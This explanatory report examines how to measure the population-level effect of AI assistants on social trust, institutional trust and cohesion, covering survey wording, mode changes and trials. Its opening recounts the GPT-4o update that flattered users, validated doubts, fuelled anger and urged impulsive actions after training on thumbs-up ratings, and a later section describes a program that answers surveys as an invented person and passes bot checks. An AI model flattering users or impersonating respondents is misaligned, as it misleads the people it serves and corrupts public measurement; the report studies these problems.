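# Measuring the aggregate effect of AI assistants on public trust and cohesion

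## Why checking answers one at a time cannot reveal an effect on a population

AI assistants are general-purpose conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for information, advice and everyday tasks. About half of American adults now use them. Developers and researchers judge these systems mostly by whether each answer is correct, helpful and safe. Those judgments don't show whether widespread use makes people trust their neighbours, courts and scientists more or less. An episode at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, shows how much the usual tests can miss even when judging the answers themselves.

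OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company could see that the model flattered its users and agreed with them far too readily, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy, and on Monday staff began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

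Offline evaluations of the update, in which staff run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new model, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch reported that it felt "slightly off", but they had not been explicitly asked to check for sycophancy, and no pre-launch test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good test results and launched the update. Its early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of these changes rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

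Sycophancy is comparatively easy to detect, though. A reader who knows what to look for can find it in a single conversation, and OpenAI set about adding tests for it after the episode. The change was also abrupt, so users could compare one week's ChatGPT with the previous week's. An effect on trust between people may not be visible in a single conversation or appear suddenly. A thumbs-up does not show whether the person who gave it later rang a friend or thought worse of a neighbour, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports measuring anything of that kind.

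### What there is to measure

The aggregate effect of AI assistants is the difference between a population's state with assistants in use and the state it would have been in without them. The population includes people who never use an assistant, so effects on them count.

Social trust, or generalised trust, is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, courts, science and the press. Social cohesion is a looser term for how well a society holds together, and researchers usually measure it through trust, belonging, participation and relations between groups. An assistant might raise or lower any of these. For example, a clear explanation of a court's ruling could raise confidence in courts, or lower it if the ruling was bad, and not everyone would consider that loss of confidence a harm.

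The best recent figures on chatbot use come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was worded slightly differently. Some 24% use them daily and 4% almost constantly. ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, compared with 24% for Gemini. The most common purpose is searching for information (42%), while 13% get news from chatbots, 10% use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% use them for companionship. AI summaries at the top of search results are read by 60% of adults, so AI-written answers reach many people who would not call themselves chatbot users.

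### How harmless answers can add up

The simplest way a population effect can arise is for small effects on individuals to add up. Suppose that using a chatbot lowers a person's chance of trusting strangers by 2 percentage points (an invented figure) and has no effect on anybody else. With 49% of adults using chatbots, the national share of people who trust strangers falls by 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 points. In a population of roughly 265 million adults, that is about 2.6 million fewer people who trust strangers.

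Suppose 33% of a chatbot's roughly 130 million users trust strangers, but 35% would have done so without it. That is 2.6 million fewer people who trust strangers, yet an auditor who read everything the users had typed could not identify the people affected. Their conversations need not contain anything false, rude or unsafe, and some other users will have lost or gained trust for unrelated reasons. The auditor would also miss an increase of the same size. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a harm can be too small to detect in individual interactions and still become plain at the level of a whole system.

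Giving many people the same slant can affect public debate in ways that counting those people does not capture. Rivals can publicly challenge a newspaper's slanted story, but they do not see the slant an assistant may give to millions of people in private. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues use the term "belief homogenisation" for the narrowing of framings in public debate when many people rely on a few similar models. The experiments they cite support parts of this, though neither measured the effect on a society. Padmakumar and He (2024) found less diversity of ideas in the output of language models than in human writing, and Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also say that some standardisation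 is useful and that they do not expect AI to convert populations to a single ideology.

An auditor who checks answers one at a time is unlikely to notice such narrowing, because each answer may frame the question defensibly and the missing framings are not in the transcript. Checking single answers also misses whether people share the same errors. An earlier version of this argument, *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), cites Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that a majority can be more reliable than its members if their mistakes are independent. Voters who take their facts from the same assistant share its mistakes, so they don't meet that condition.

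The same paper also describes the opposite tendency. An assistant that remembers its user and aims to please may harden whatever that user already believes, so that people's views move apart while the average answer stays moderate. The paper concedes that it is hard to predict which tendency would be stronger. Hardening is not inevitable, because an assistant that knows a person's values could put an opponent's case in terms that the person finds sympathetic. The paper expresses doubt that commercial incentives favour this, which is a judgement about markets and not a finding.

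Other effects occur between conversations. Someone who takes a worry to an assistant one night may not take it to a sister the next day, and the transcript will contain only a kind and sensible reply. Weidinger and colleagues mention Turkle's (2011) hypothesis that isolation from overuse of technology may show up only after frequent exposure, and between a user's interactions with it. Going by Pew's figures, this probably concerns far fewer people than chatbot use as a whole, since one adult in ten seeks emotional support from a chatbot, although a question to an assistant can also replace a question to a colleague. The effect could be good or bad, since assistants may instead displace television or help somebody write the message that ends a quarrel. To find out which, a researcher needs to know how people spend the rest of the day, which conversation logs don't record.

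Finally, AI can affect people who never use it. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that an AI system may still decide such a person's insurance claim or waiting time in an emergency department. They call this ambient exposure, as distinct from personal use. Assistants also reach non-users through other people's writing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a government agency that invites public comments and checks every sender's identity, so that no submission is fraudulent. Officials have long read a fluent, well-argued letter as a sign that its writer cared and knew the subject. Once assistants draft most letters, fluency no longer shows either, and officials can misjudge what the public wants even though each letter is admissible. A letter that a citizen wrote by hand may count for less. If that citizen then loses confidence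 in government, the cause is thousands of harmless conversations that other people had with assistants.

### Some ideas from statistics

An effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter, which is called the counterfactual. If trust falls in a year when chatbot use rises, an election or a recession may account for the whole fall. Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%, in Pew Research Center's survey), and age groups differed in their trust long before chatbots existed. Users cannot report the effect either. When Pew asked about chatbots and people's own relationships, 6% of adults said that chatbots help, 7% that they hurt, and 35% that they do neither, but respondents could only guess what their relationships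 would have been like without chatbots.

Researchers can estimate the counterfactual by random assignment, letting chance decide who uses an assistant and who does not. With enough people, the two groups will be much alike in age, politics, temperament and everything else, so the group without the assistant shows roughly how the other group would have fared without it. A difference in trust at the end that is larger than chance would produce is an effect of the assignment. But both groups live in the same society. If assistants change the news, the agencies or the neighbours, they change them for the comparison group too, and comparing the groups misses that part of the effect. This is an example of what statisticians call interference, and it matters a great deal for measuring aggregate effects.

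Chance also limits what any one survey can show, because a different random sample would have given slightly different answers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a simple random sample of 5,119 people, the size of Pew's, in which 35% express trust in strangers, the interval runs from about 33.7% to 36.3%. A real poll's interval is usually wider because pollsters weight their samples. The 1-point fall in the earlier example, which represents 2.6 million people, fits inside that range. For the same reason, an interval that includes zero does not prove that an effect is absent, since the study may have been too small to detect it.

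Some surveys ask about trust with a yes-or-no question, and others use a scale from 0 to 10. To compare their results, researchers divide an effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out answers are in the population. On a 0-to-10 scale with an SD of 2.5, a rise of 0.25 points is 0.1 SD. For a yes-or-no question to which 35% answer yes, the SD is √(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.48. A 2-percentage-point fall among users is therefore about 0.04 SD, and the 1-percentage-point fall in the whole population is about 0.02 SD.

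People in trials do not always do as the researchers ask. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people to use an assistant every day and 600 comply. Comparing only those 600 with the control group would undo the randomisation, because people who comply differ from those who don't. Researchers therefore compare everyone they asked with everyone in the control group, and the difference is called the intent-to-treat effect. If using the assistant lowers trust by 2 points, the other 400 are unaffected, and nobody in the control group uses it, the intent-to-treat effect is a fall of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points.

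Even when everybody complies, a trial measures the effect of being in the group, which is not necessarily the effect of what the chatbot said. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains why. A leaflet is the same for every reader, but a chatbot can ask people why they disagree, or change its tone when they turn hostile. A suspicious person and a trusting person in the same group will therefore have different conversations, and their temperaments may also affect how they answer the trust question afterwards. A researcher who sorts the transcripts by content, and then checks which users ended up more trusting, mixes the effect of the chatbot's words with the effect of the users' temperaments. A trial can find effects by comparing groups, but it does not make reading transcripts a way to find them.

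### The call for evaluation at the level of populations

Much later work on this argument uses a framework from Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which divides the evaluation of AI systems into three layers. Capability evaluation examines a system and its output. Human-interaction evaluation examines the system's effects on the people who use it. Systemic-impact evaluation examines its effects on the surrounding society, economy or environment. For misinformation, these layers would test whether a model produces false statements, whether readers believe them, and whether public knowledge or trust in the media changes as a result. The framework comes from safety engineering, where engineers have long known that a system can fail even when every component works as intended.

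The team then gathered the evaluations of generative AI's social and ethical risks that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 2023. Most were in the capability layer, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) applies the layers to assistants, which it defines as systems that plan and carry out actions for a user. This is a narrower class than the chatbots most people know. The paper gives model developers the main responsibility for testing capabilities, and product developers, often the same companies, the main responsibility for testing interaction with users. It argues that public bodies and other outside groups are better placed to study society at large, because they have expertise that AI developers lack.

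*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities from 257 computing papers, nearly all published by 2023. The measures assess the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%) more often than the interaction between user and output (25.4%), though some fall under more than one heading. Solidarity, perhaps the closest item on the list to social cohesion, is one of seven principles that together account for only about a tenth of the measures. Trust has 84 measures, but nearly all of them concern a user's interaction with a system's output, not whether people trust one another.

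In 2026 researchers made the demand more specific. In February, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked for evaluations at the scale of populations and institutions, with outcomes such as diversity of opinion and polarisation. They noted that studies had shown language models shifting individual beliefs, but that population-level analyses were still lacking. Their own proposal relies on simulated publics, however, and a simulation can only reflect what its designers know about how people influence each other. Parikh and colleagues, writing about health in April, put more emphasis on real populations. They compare a short experiment with AI to studying diet through a single meal in a laboratory, which can reveal a mechanism but not the effects of eating that way for years. They want researchers to follow people over time and to make use of changes in policy or in model versions.

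Not everyone accepts that a separate kind of evaluation is necessary. One objection is that well-aligned models, which do what their users and developers properly want, will not cause such harms. This seems wrong in the case of the agency flooded with polite, admissible letters. The objection is stronger for sycophancy, which OpenAI could reduce by changing the model. Another objection is that societies adapt, as they did to the printing press. They may well adapt, but that would itself change the aggregate effect, and only repeated measurement would detect the change.

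Most benchmarks still score isolated answers, largely for practical reasons. Developers test a model regularly while building it, and questions with checkable answers give them quick scores. An effect on trust might take months to appear, by which time the model has changed. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year. Trials with people are also expensive. They require participants, skill in experimental design and ethical review, which Gabriel and colleagues note are sometimes rare in organisations that build assistants. Some effects also emerge only once a system is in wide use, so tests before release cannot detect them.

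The newest benchmarks test conversations rather than single answers. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, argue that some behaviour, such as encouraging dependence, becomes worrying only through repetition, so a score for one reply will miss it. They ran ten leading models through 48,540 conversations of six turns each and had another model judge the results on 809 metrics. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This is a real advance in describing what assistants do, but a language model plays the users, so the benchmark cannot measure whether people come to trust their neighbours more or less.

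## Measuring trust and cohesion with surveys

Researchers who want to know whether trust has changed must ask people or observe their behaviour, because a language model cannot substitute for the public. Nearly all the long-running records come from surveys. The most widely used question begins "Generally speaking, would you say that most people can be trusted", and offers the alternative that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". It appears in the General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has run in the United States since 1972, and in many Pew Research Center polls. The World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries, uses slightly different wording. In the European Social Survey, people answer on a scale from 0 to 10 between the same two options.

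### Levels, trends and wording

The share of American adults who told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018, according to *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025). A Pew survey of 36,908 adults in 2023–24 also found 34%. The decline therefore happened before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Much of it came from generational turnover. Each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before, so average trust can fall as older people die, even if no individual becomes less trusting. Anyone estimating the effect of AI assistants would need to account for this generational change.

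Trends differ in other countries. In the World Values Survey, trust rose by around 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025), which covers 25 countries, the share of people who said most others can be trusted ranged from 14% in Turkey to 83% in Sweden. Since 2020, that share had risen 13 points in Germany and fallen 6 points in France. The same period included a pandemic, a burst of inflation and the arrival of chatbots.

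The same 25-country survey puts the United States at 55%, not 34%, because the alternative answer here is that most people *can't* be trusted. Someone who thinks most people are honest but still locks the front door has no good answer to the standard question, but can easily answer this one. Brown and Horowitz (2019), in *Rethinking the Classic Social Trust Question Wording*, compared five versions in early 2018 by randomly assigning each to about 1,250 American adults. They also correlated the answers with trust in neighbours, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

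| Choice offered | Share trusting | Correlation with trust in neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted, or can't be too careful | 36% | 0.17 |
| Most people can be trusted, or cannot be trusted | 57% | 0.11 |
| Can, or cannot, be trusted to do the right thing | 57% | 0.29 |
| Trust most people a great deal, a fair amount, not too much, not at all | 62% (top two answers) | 0.28 |
| Scale from 0 to 10 | 54% (6 to 10) or 41% (7 to 10) | 0.21 |

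With the standard wording, 42% of men and 31% of women were trusting. When the alternative answer was that most people cannot be trusted, the figures were 57% and 56%. Brown and Horowitz suggest that the standard wording may conflate trust with caution, and women may have more reason to be careful. The gap between white and non-white respondents hardly changed (17 points with one wording, 19 with the other), so caution probably doesn't explain that gap. In Pew's later surveys, women were somewhat less trusting with both wordings, which suggests that caution doesn't explain all of the gender gap either.

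The distinction matters for AI because an assistant that teaches its users to recognise scams may lead some of them to agree that you can't be too careful. The standard measure of trust would then fall, even though these users' opinion of most people hadn't changed. Researchers might detect this if they also offered "cannot be trusted" as an answer.

### Whom people picture, and what they do

The phrase "most people" in trust questions is vague. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked survey respondents whom they had thought of while answering. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?*, report that in the British data from that study, 42% of the answers concerned people the respondent knew and 22% concerned strangers. Respondents who had thought of people they knew reported substantially more trust. Two people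 who trust strangers equally can therefore give different answers because one thought of a relative and the other of a stranger.

*How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (Delhey, Newton and Welzel, 2011) reached a more reassuring conclusion with a different method. It used World Values Survey data from 51 countries, where people answered the standard question and also rated their trust in familiar and unfamiliar groups. In 41 countries, answers about "most people" were associated mainly with trust in the unfamiliar groups. The circle of people that respondents had in mind, or radius of trust, was narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones, and adjusting for it changed some countries' rankings dramatically. The two results are compatible because a respondent may think of a colleague while answering and still give an answer consistent with a general view of strangers.

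For research on AI, the main worry is that assistants could change whom people have in mind when they answer trust questions. People who consult an assistant instead of a colleague may think of fewer colleagues when surveyed, so the trust they report could fall even if their view of strangers hasn't changed. Wording can reduce this problem. Landesvatter and Bauer randomly assigned several questions to American respondents, asked what they had been thinking of, and used a trained language model to classify the replies. Questions that mentioned a "stranger" came closest to measuring trust in unknown people. Respondents seemed to think of more people they knew when the questions were more specific, asking whether a stranger would repay a loan or keep a secret, although in theory such questions should have left less room for interpretation.

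A harder test is whether survey answers predict behaviour. In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues had pairs of Harvard students play a trust game. One student received $15 and could send any part of it to a partner. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. Sending money is profitable only if the partner returns enough, so the amount sent serves as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness. Students who had said that most people can be trusted did not send noticeably more, but they did return more, so the survey question seemed to identify trustworthy people better than trusting ones. Questions about past conduct, such as lending possessions to friends, better predicted how much a student sent.

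Later work partly supported the survey question. In *Understanding Trust* (2013), Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales argued that the amount a player sends reflects both what the player expects the partner to do and how the player feels about risk and about giving money away. The survey question mostly captures the expectation. Naef and Schupp (2009) wrote three short statements about trusting strangers which, in a representative German sample, matched behaviour in the game better than the usual question did. A question that captures expectations may be enough for studying AI assistants, because an assistant's answers seem most likely to change what people believe about others. But a one-point change in survey answers does not imply a one-point change in behaviour. In Pew's data, trusting people are more likely to say that they would water a neighbour's plants (82% against 67%), but social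 trust is only modestly associated with attending community meetings or working on local problems.

### Trust in institutions

Questions about institutions name the object of trust, which makes them less vague. In 2017 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, published *Guidelines on Measuring Trust* to make national statistics more comparable. The guidelines recommend a 0-to-10 scale and a small core of questions about trust in other people, parliament, the police and the civil service. According to the guidelines, there is stronger evidence that the questions about other people are valid than that the questions about institutions are, which researchers have less often been able to check against behaviour.

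The OECD's own survey uses that scale and defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will act in line with one's expectation of positive behaviour. *Drivers of trust over time* (OECD, 2026), based on fieldwork from late 2025 in most countries, reports that 40% of people across 33 member countries chose 6 or more for their national government, 43% chose 4 or less and 15% chose the midpoint. Trust in the police and courts was higher. Among the 18 countries with data from all three rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust in national government was 43.2% in 2021, 40.8% in 2023 and 42.7% in 2025. Trust therefore did not collapse in these countries as ChatGPT was released and spread, although the figures cannot show how it would have changed without ChatGPT.

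The United States did not take part, and the figures usually quoted for it come from a different kind of question. Since 1958, American pollsters have asked how often people trust the federal government to do the right thing. The answers on offer run from "just about always" through "most of the time" down to "only some of the time". The Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) reports that 17% chose one of the top two answers in Pew's 2025 polling. The difference between this figure and the OECD's 40% does not show that Americans are less than half as trusting. As iMediaEthics points out in *Is Public Distrust in Government at the 'Boiling Point'?*, analysts count "only some of the time" as distrust, although those respondents say they sometimes trust the government.

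The General Social Survey (GSS) asks how much confidence people have in those running an institution, so the answers partly reflect opinions of the current leaders. A new president or a scandal can therefore hide any effect AI assistants have on people's view of courts or parliaments. More concrete questions help, such as the OECD's question about how likely a government is to base a decision on the best available evidence (42% think it likely). An assistant could plausibly change that belief by explaining how officials reached a decision, and a researcher could compare the belief with what governments do.

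### Cohesion has parts, and they can move apart

Trust is only one element of social cohesion. In *Reconsidering Social Cohesion* (2006), Chan, To and Chan proposed a definition that many researchers have found practical because it can be turned into a grid. The grid separates relations among citizens from relations between citizens and the state, and attitudes from behaviour. Among citizens, the attitudes include trust in one another and a sense of belonging, and the behaviour includes volunteering and giving. Towards the state, the attitudes include confidence in institutions, and the behaviour includes political participation. They left out conditions such as economic equality, which may cause cohesion but are not part of it. An index that included equality could not be used to test whether equality promotes cohesion, and an index that included AI use could not be used to test whether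 AI use affects it.

Two well-known indices divide social cohesion differently. The index from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, has nine dimensions in three groups. The first group, social relations, covers networks, trust in people and acceptance of diversity. The second, connectedness, covers identification with the country, trust in institutions and a sense of fairness. The third, orientation towards the common good, covers helpfulness, respect for rules and civic participation. Australia's Scanlon index, whose 2007 level is set at 100, has five domains: belonging, worth, social justice, political participation, and acceptance or rejection of people from other backgrounds.

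A single index built from several domains can hide changes that offset each other. For example, an index might average five equally weighted domains that all start at 100. Assistants help people write to their representatives and sign up to campaigns, so participation rises to 110. The same people see less of their neighbours, so belonging falls to 90. The average is (110 + 90 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 5, which is still 100, so the index would show no effect when there had been two. If the changes were slightly different, the choice of weights could determine whether the index showed a gain or a loss.

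Averages over people and countries conceal changes in trust. Pew asked the same 4,451 Americans the trust question in March 2020 and February 2025. Some 14% went from distrust to trust and 11% went the other way, so a quarter of the sample changed their answer but the net change was only 3 points. Part of this is probably noise from people who hover between the two answers, but Silver and colleagues found that people who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust. In the OECD survey, the stable average combines falls in France, Greece and Chile with rises in Spain, South Korea and the United Kingdom. OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026) adds that the gap in trust between people with more and less education has widened substantially since 2021. The gap would widen if AI assistants helped educated people deal with government while others were left with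 a bad automated helpline, but several other causes would have the same effect.

Questions about trust and belonging don't measure hostility between political camps. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation, the dislike of people on the other political side, with a "feeling thermometer". Respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and the measure is the gap between their ratings of their own side and the other. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) puts the average American gap at 27.4 points in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. Respondents can interpret "the other party" in different ways, as they can "most people" in trust questions. Druckman and Levendusky (2019) found that respondents asked about a party tend to think of politicians, whom they like less than they like ordinary voters. A trial meant to detect changes in how citizens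 regard each other should therefore have respondents rate each party's voters.

To measure whether people agree on basic facts, a survey needs separate questions with answers that researchers can check, such as whether unemployment rose last year. Partisans sometimes give the answer that flatters their side even when they know better. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues found that small payments for correct answers and for admitting ignorance sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. It also helps to record agreement and accuracy separately, because people who all took the same mistaken figure from the same assistant would agree with each other and still be wrong.

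### Trust that people deserve

Lower trust isn't necessarily a harm. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), and in earlier lectures, that we should aim to trust people and institutions that are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand, and not those that aren't, rather than simply to trust more. A pensioner who stops believing a fraudulent caller has lost some trust and is better off. An assistant that helps patients understand a hospital's bad safety record may justifiably lower their trust in that hospital. One that persuades them to trust the hospital anyway does harm, although the survey will record an improvement.

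Without a separate measure of trustworthiness, a survey cannot show whether trust is a habit of mind or a response to how others really behave. Ermisch and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring people's trust*, note that it is no use asking respondents whether they are trustworthy, since everyone would say yes. Separate measures exist for some purposes. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at front desks in 40 countries and counted how many the staff tried to return. For institutions, one could use audited waiting times, error rates or corruption cases.

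Greece shows how far trust in government can diverge from performance. The share of Greeks who tended to trust their government fell from more than half in 2004 to 7% in 2012, at the worst point of the economic crisis. Since 2020, unemployment has fallen from 16% to 8.5%, and digital services have greatly shortened the wait for new pensions. Yet trust in the national government dropped between 2023 and 2025 in the OECD's survey. The OECD suggests that perceptions lag behind improvements, especially after a long crisis. Greeks may also be judging the government on things those indicators don't measure. Either way, an assistant that informed them accurately about pensions and unemployment could raise trust by bringing it closer to the government's actual record.

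Trust can also change in response to very little information. Collins and Jones (2023), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, randomly varied one phrase in a 2020–2021 survey. People rated their trust in those in charge of American police precincts at 4.53 on a 7-point scale, but at 3.73 when the question specified precincts "that use Artificial Intelligence systems". With the same change, ratings fell by 0.42 points for companies and by less for hospitals, and rose slightly for government agencies. The survey did not tell respondents what the systems did or how well they worked. Some may have had good reasons for suspicion, such as reports of biased algorithms, but a drop as large as the one for police after a mere mention of AI can hardly reflect a considered judgement of each institution's merits.

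The best evidence that stated trust and behaviour can diverge comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German daily that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers, nearly all subscribers, took one of two short quizzes, assigned at random. One quiz showed pairs of pictures and asked which were AI-generated, and 28% of answers were correct. The comparison quiz showed real news pictures and asked which countries they were taken in, and 88% of answers were correct.

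The AI quiz made readers much more worried about misinformation, by about 0.31 SD. It also lowered their stated trust in news sources, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.05 SD on average. A study based only on the questionnaire would have reported modest damage to trust in the press, but the team also tracked the browsing and subscriptions of about 6,000 participants. In the three days after the quiz, those who had struggled with the fake pictures visited the newspaper's pages about 2.5% more than the comparison group. Five months later, they were 1.1 percentage points more likely to have kept their subscriptions, a drop of about a third in the cancellation rate.

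Campante and colleagues explain the combination of lower trust and higher use with a simple model in which readers want accurate information. If AI makes every source less reliable, but a careful newspaper can limit the damage to its own pages, the newspaper becomes less trustworthy yet more valuable than the alternatives. A reader can sensibly trust it a little less and use it more. This is not obviously a loss by O'Neill's standard, because readers learned from the quiz how hard fakes are to spot and turned to a source with a good record. It is less clear that they were right to trust that source less, since their taking a quiz did not make its journalism any worse.

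The result is only a limited guide to the effects of AI assistants. The readers learned about fake images and did not use a chatbot. They already trusted the newspaper almost as much as the scale allowed (2.91 out of 3), and people without such a trusted source might give up on news instead. The extra visits came from heavy readers, with essentially no change among light ones. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in concern about misinformation. Visits are also an imperfect measure of trust, because someone may visit a newspaper more often out of anxiety. Studies of assistants would benefit from collecting both survey and behavioural data where possible.

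### What breaks a time series

Tracking a trend requires measuring the same thing the same way each time, and trust surveys have recently stopped doing so. Until 2018, interviewers for the General Social Survey (GSS) mostly visited people at home. The pandemic prevented the 2020 round, the 2021 survey took place mainly online, and since 2022 the GSS has mixed home visits with web questionnaires. *Well-Being in America*, an analysis of the GSS data, puts the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted at 26% in 2022 and 25% in 2024, the lowest in the series. Between those two rounds, Pew asked the same question and found 34%. The GSS changed its method within two years of ChatGPT's release, so a line drawn through the data would show trust dropping just as chatbots arrived.

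Small details of presentation can account for part of such a drop. GSS interviewers had always recorded "it depends" when a respondent volunteered it, but they never offered it. On the web, NORC had to decide whether to show it. *The Effect of Question Presentation in Web-based Surveys* (Sparkman, Wells and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that showed such options to a random part of the web sample. Showing them significantly changed the answers on nearly every item, including the one on trust. Presumably, some people who would otherwise have said that most people can be trusted chose "it depends" instead.

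Questions about institutions have similar problems. NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* found that people who answered online expressed less confidence in education, Congress and medicine than people who spoke to an interviewer. They may have felt freer to criticize institutions online, but NORC warns that different kinds of people also chose each method. The European Social Survey is now moving from interviews to self-completed questionnaires. When it tried both methods in Finland in 2021–22, the average answer to the trust question was 6.94 with an interviewer and 6.44 without. That difference is about 0.2 SD, roughly ten times the fall in the previous section's hypothetical example of a population-wide effect.

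Researchers can limit the errors that a change in survey method introduces. Pew Research Center leaves the 2021 GSS out of its trend, according to its *Methodology*. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* describes separate weights for the interviewed and online parts of the 2022 and 2024 samples, so that analysts can compare responses collected the same way. Weights can match the groups on age or education, but people who agree to an interviewer's visit may still differ in how trusting they are from people who prefer a website. The cleanest solution is to run the old and new methods side by side for several rounds, which is expensive.

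Comparisons between countries add the problem of translation. "You can't be too careful" is an idiom, and translators must find a phrase with the same degree of wariness. If a country's translation is later improved, its results may change even when people's trust has not. Survey methods also differ. In Pew's 25-country study, interviewers telephoned people in Sweden and met them face to face in Turkey, so some of the 69-point gap between the two countries could be due to the method, though surely not most of it.

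Pew's regular panel had a cumulative response rate of 3% in March 2025, counting everyone who declined to join or later dropped out. Das and Forrester's *Do People Trust Enough to Respond to Surveys?* considers whether low social trust is itself a reason for ignoring surveys. If so, the people who respond are more trusting than those who don't, and surveys will tend to overstate trust. Suppose, using invented response rates, that 34% of a population is trusting, and that 4% of trusting people respond but only 2.5% of the others do. Trusting people will make up 45% of the respondents. If the response rate among the others then falls to 2.2%, measured trust will rise to 48% even though nobody has become more trusting. Weighting by age, education and party removes some of the error, but researchers can't weight by trust itself because no census records it.

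AI is the newest threat to online surveys. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that answers surveys as an invented person, keeping its answers consistent with that person's age, education and politics. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks meant to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to flip the predicted winner in each of seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election.

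This shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. Close elections are also an extreme case, because a few answers can change who leads while barely moving the percentages. A survey's exposure to bots depends greatly on how it recruits people. Most of the OECD's national surveys use online panels with quotas, meaning that the survey company recruits volunteers until it has enough of each age group, sex and so on. Someone who wants to earn money from fake accounts can try to join such a panel. Pew mails invitations to randomly chosen addresses, so a bot cannot simply sign up, but a genuine panel member could still hand the questionnaire to an AI assistant. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, reported having used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions. The models' answers were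 more uniform and more positive than human answers, particularly when they described social groups.

AI-generated survey responses are a worse problem for measuring trust than ordinary noise, because they become more common as AI use, the thing under study, grows. Suppose that 34% of people are trusting and that AI systems come to supply 3% of survey responses, always answering that most people can be trusted. The measured share becomes 0.97 × 34% + 3%, or about 36%. Trust appears to rise by two points as AI use spreads, even though nobody has become more trusting. Face-to-face interviews with a small random subsample would expose the discrepancy, which is a good reason to keep some of them.

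### Why people cannot report the effect themselves

Surveys can also ask people directly how AI has affected them. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, surveys people around the world every two months about their use and views of AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports that 44.5% felt more certain of their beliefs after interacting with AI, while 4.8% felt less certain. CIP concludes that AI is reinforcing beliefs more powerfully than social media.

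The figure does not measure an effect, because respondents can only guess what would have happened without the chatbot. Pew's question about chatbots and relationships had the same problem. People often consult a source because they are unsure, and most sources leave them surer. In a randomised trial, a search engine or a librarian might leave just as many people more certain, which would mean the assistant had no effect of its own. The comparison with social media has the same weakness, since people open a chatbot to settle a question but may open a social media app with no question in mind.

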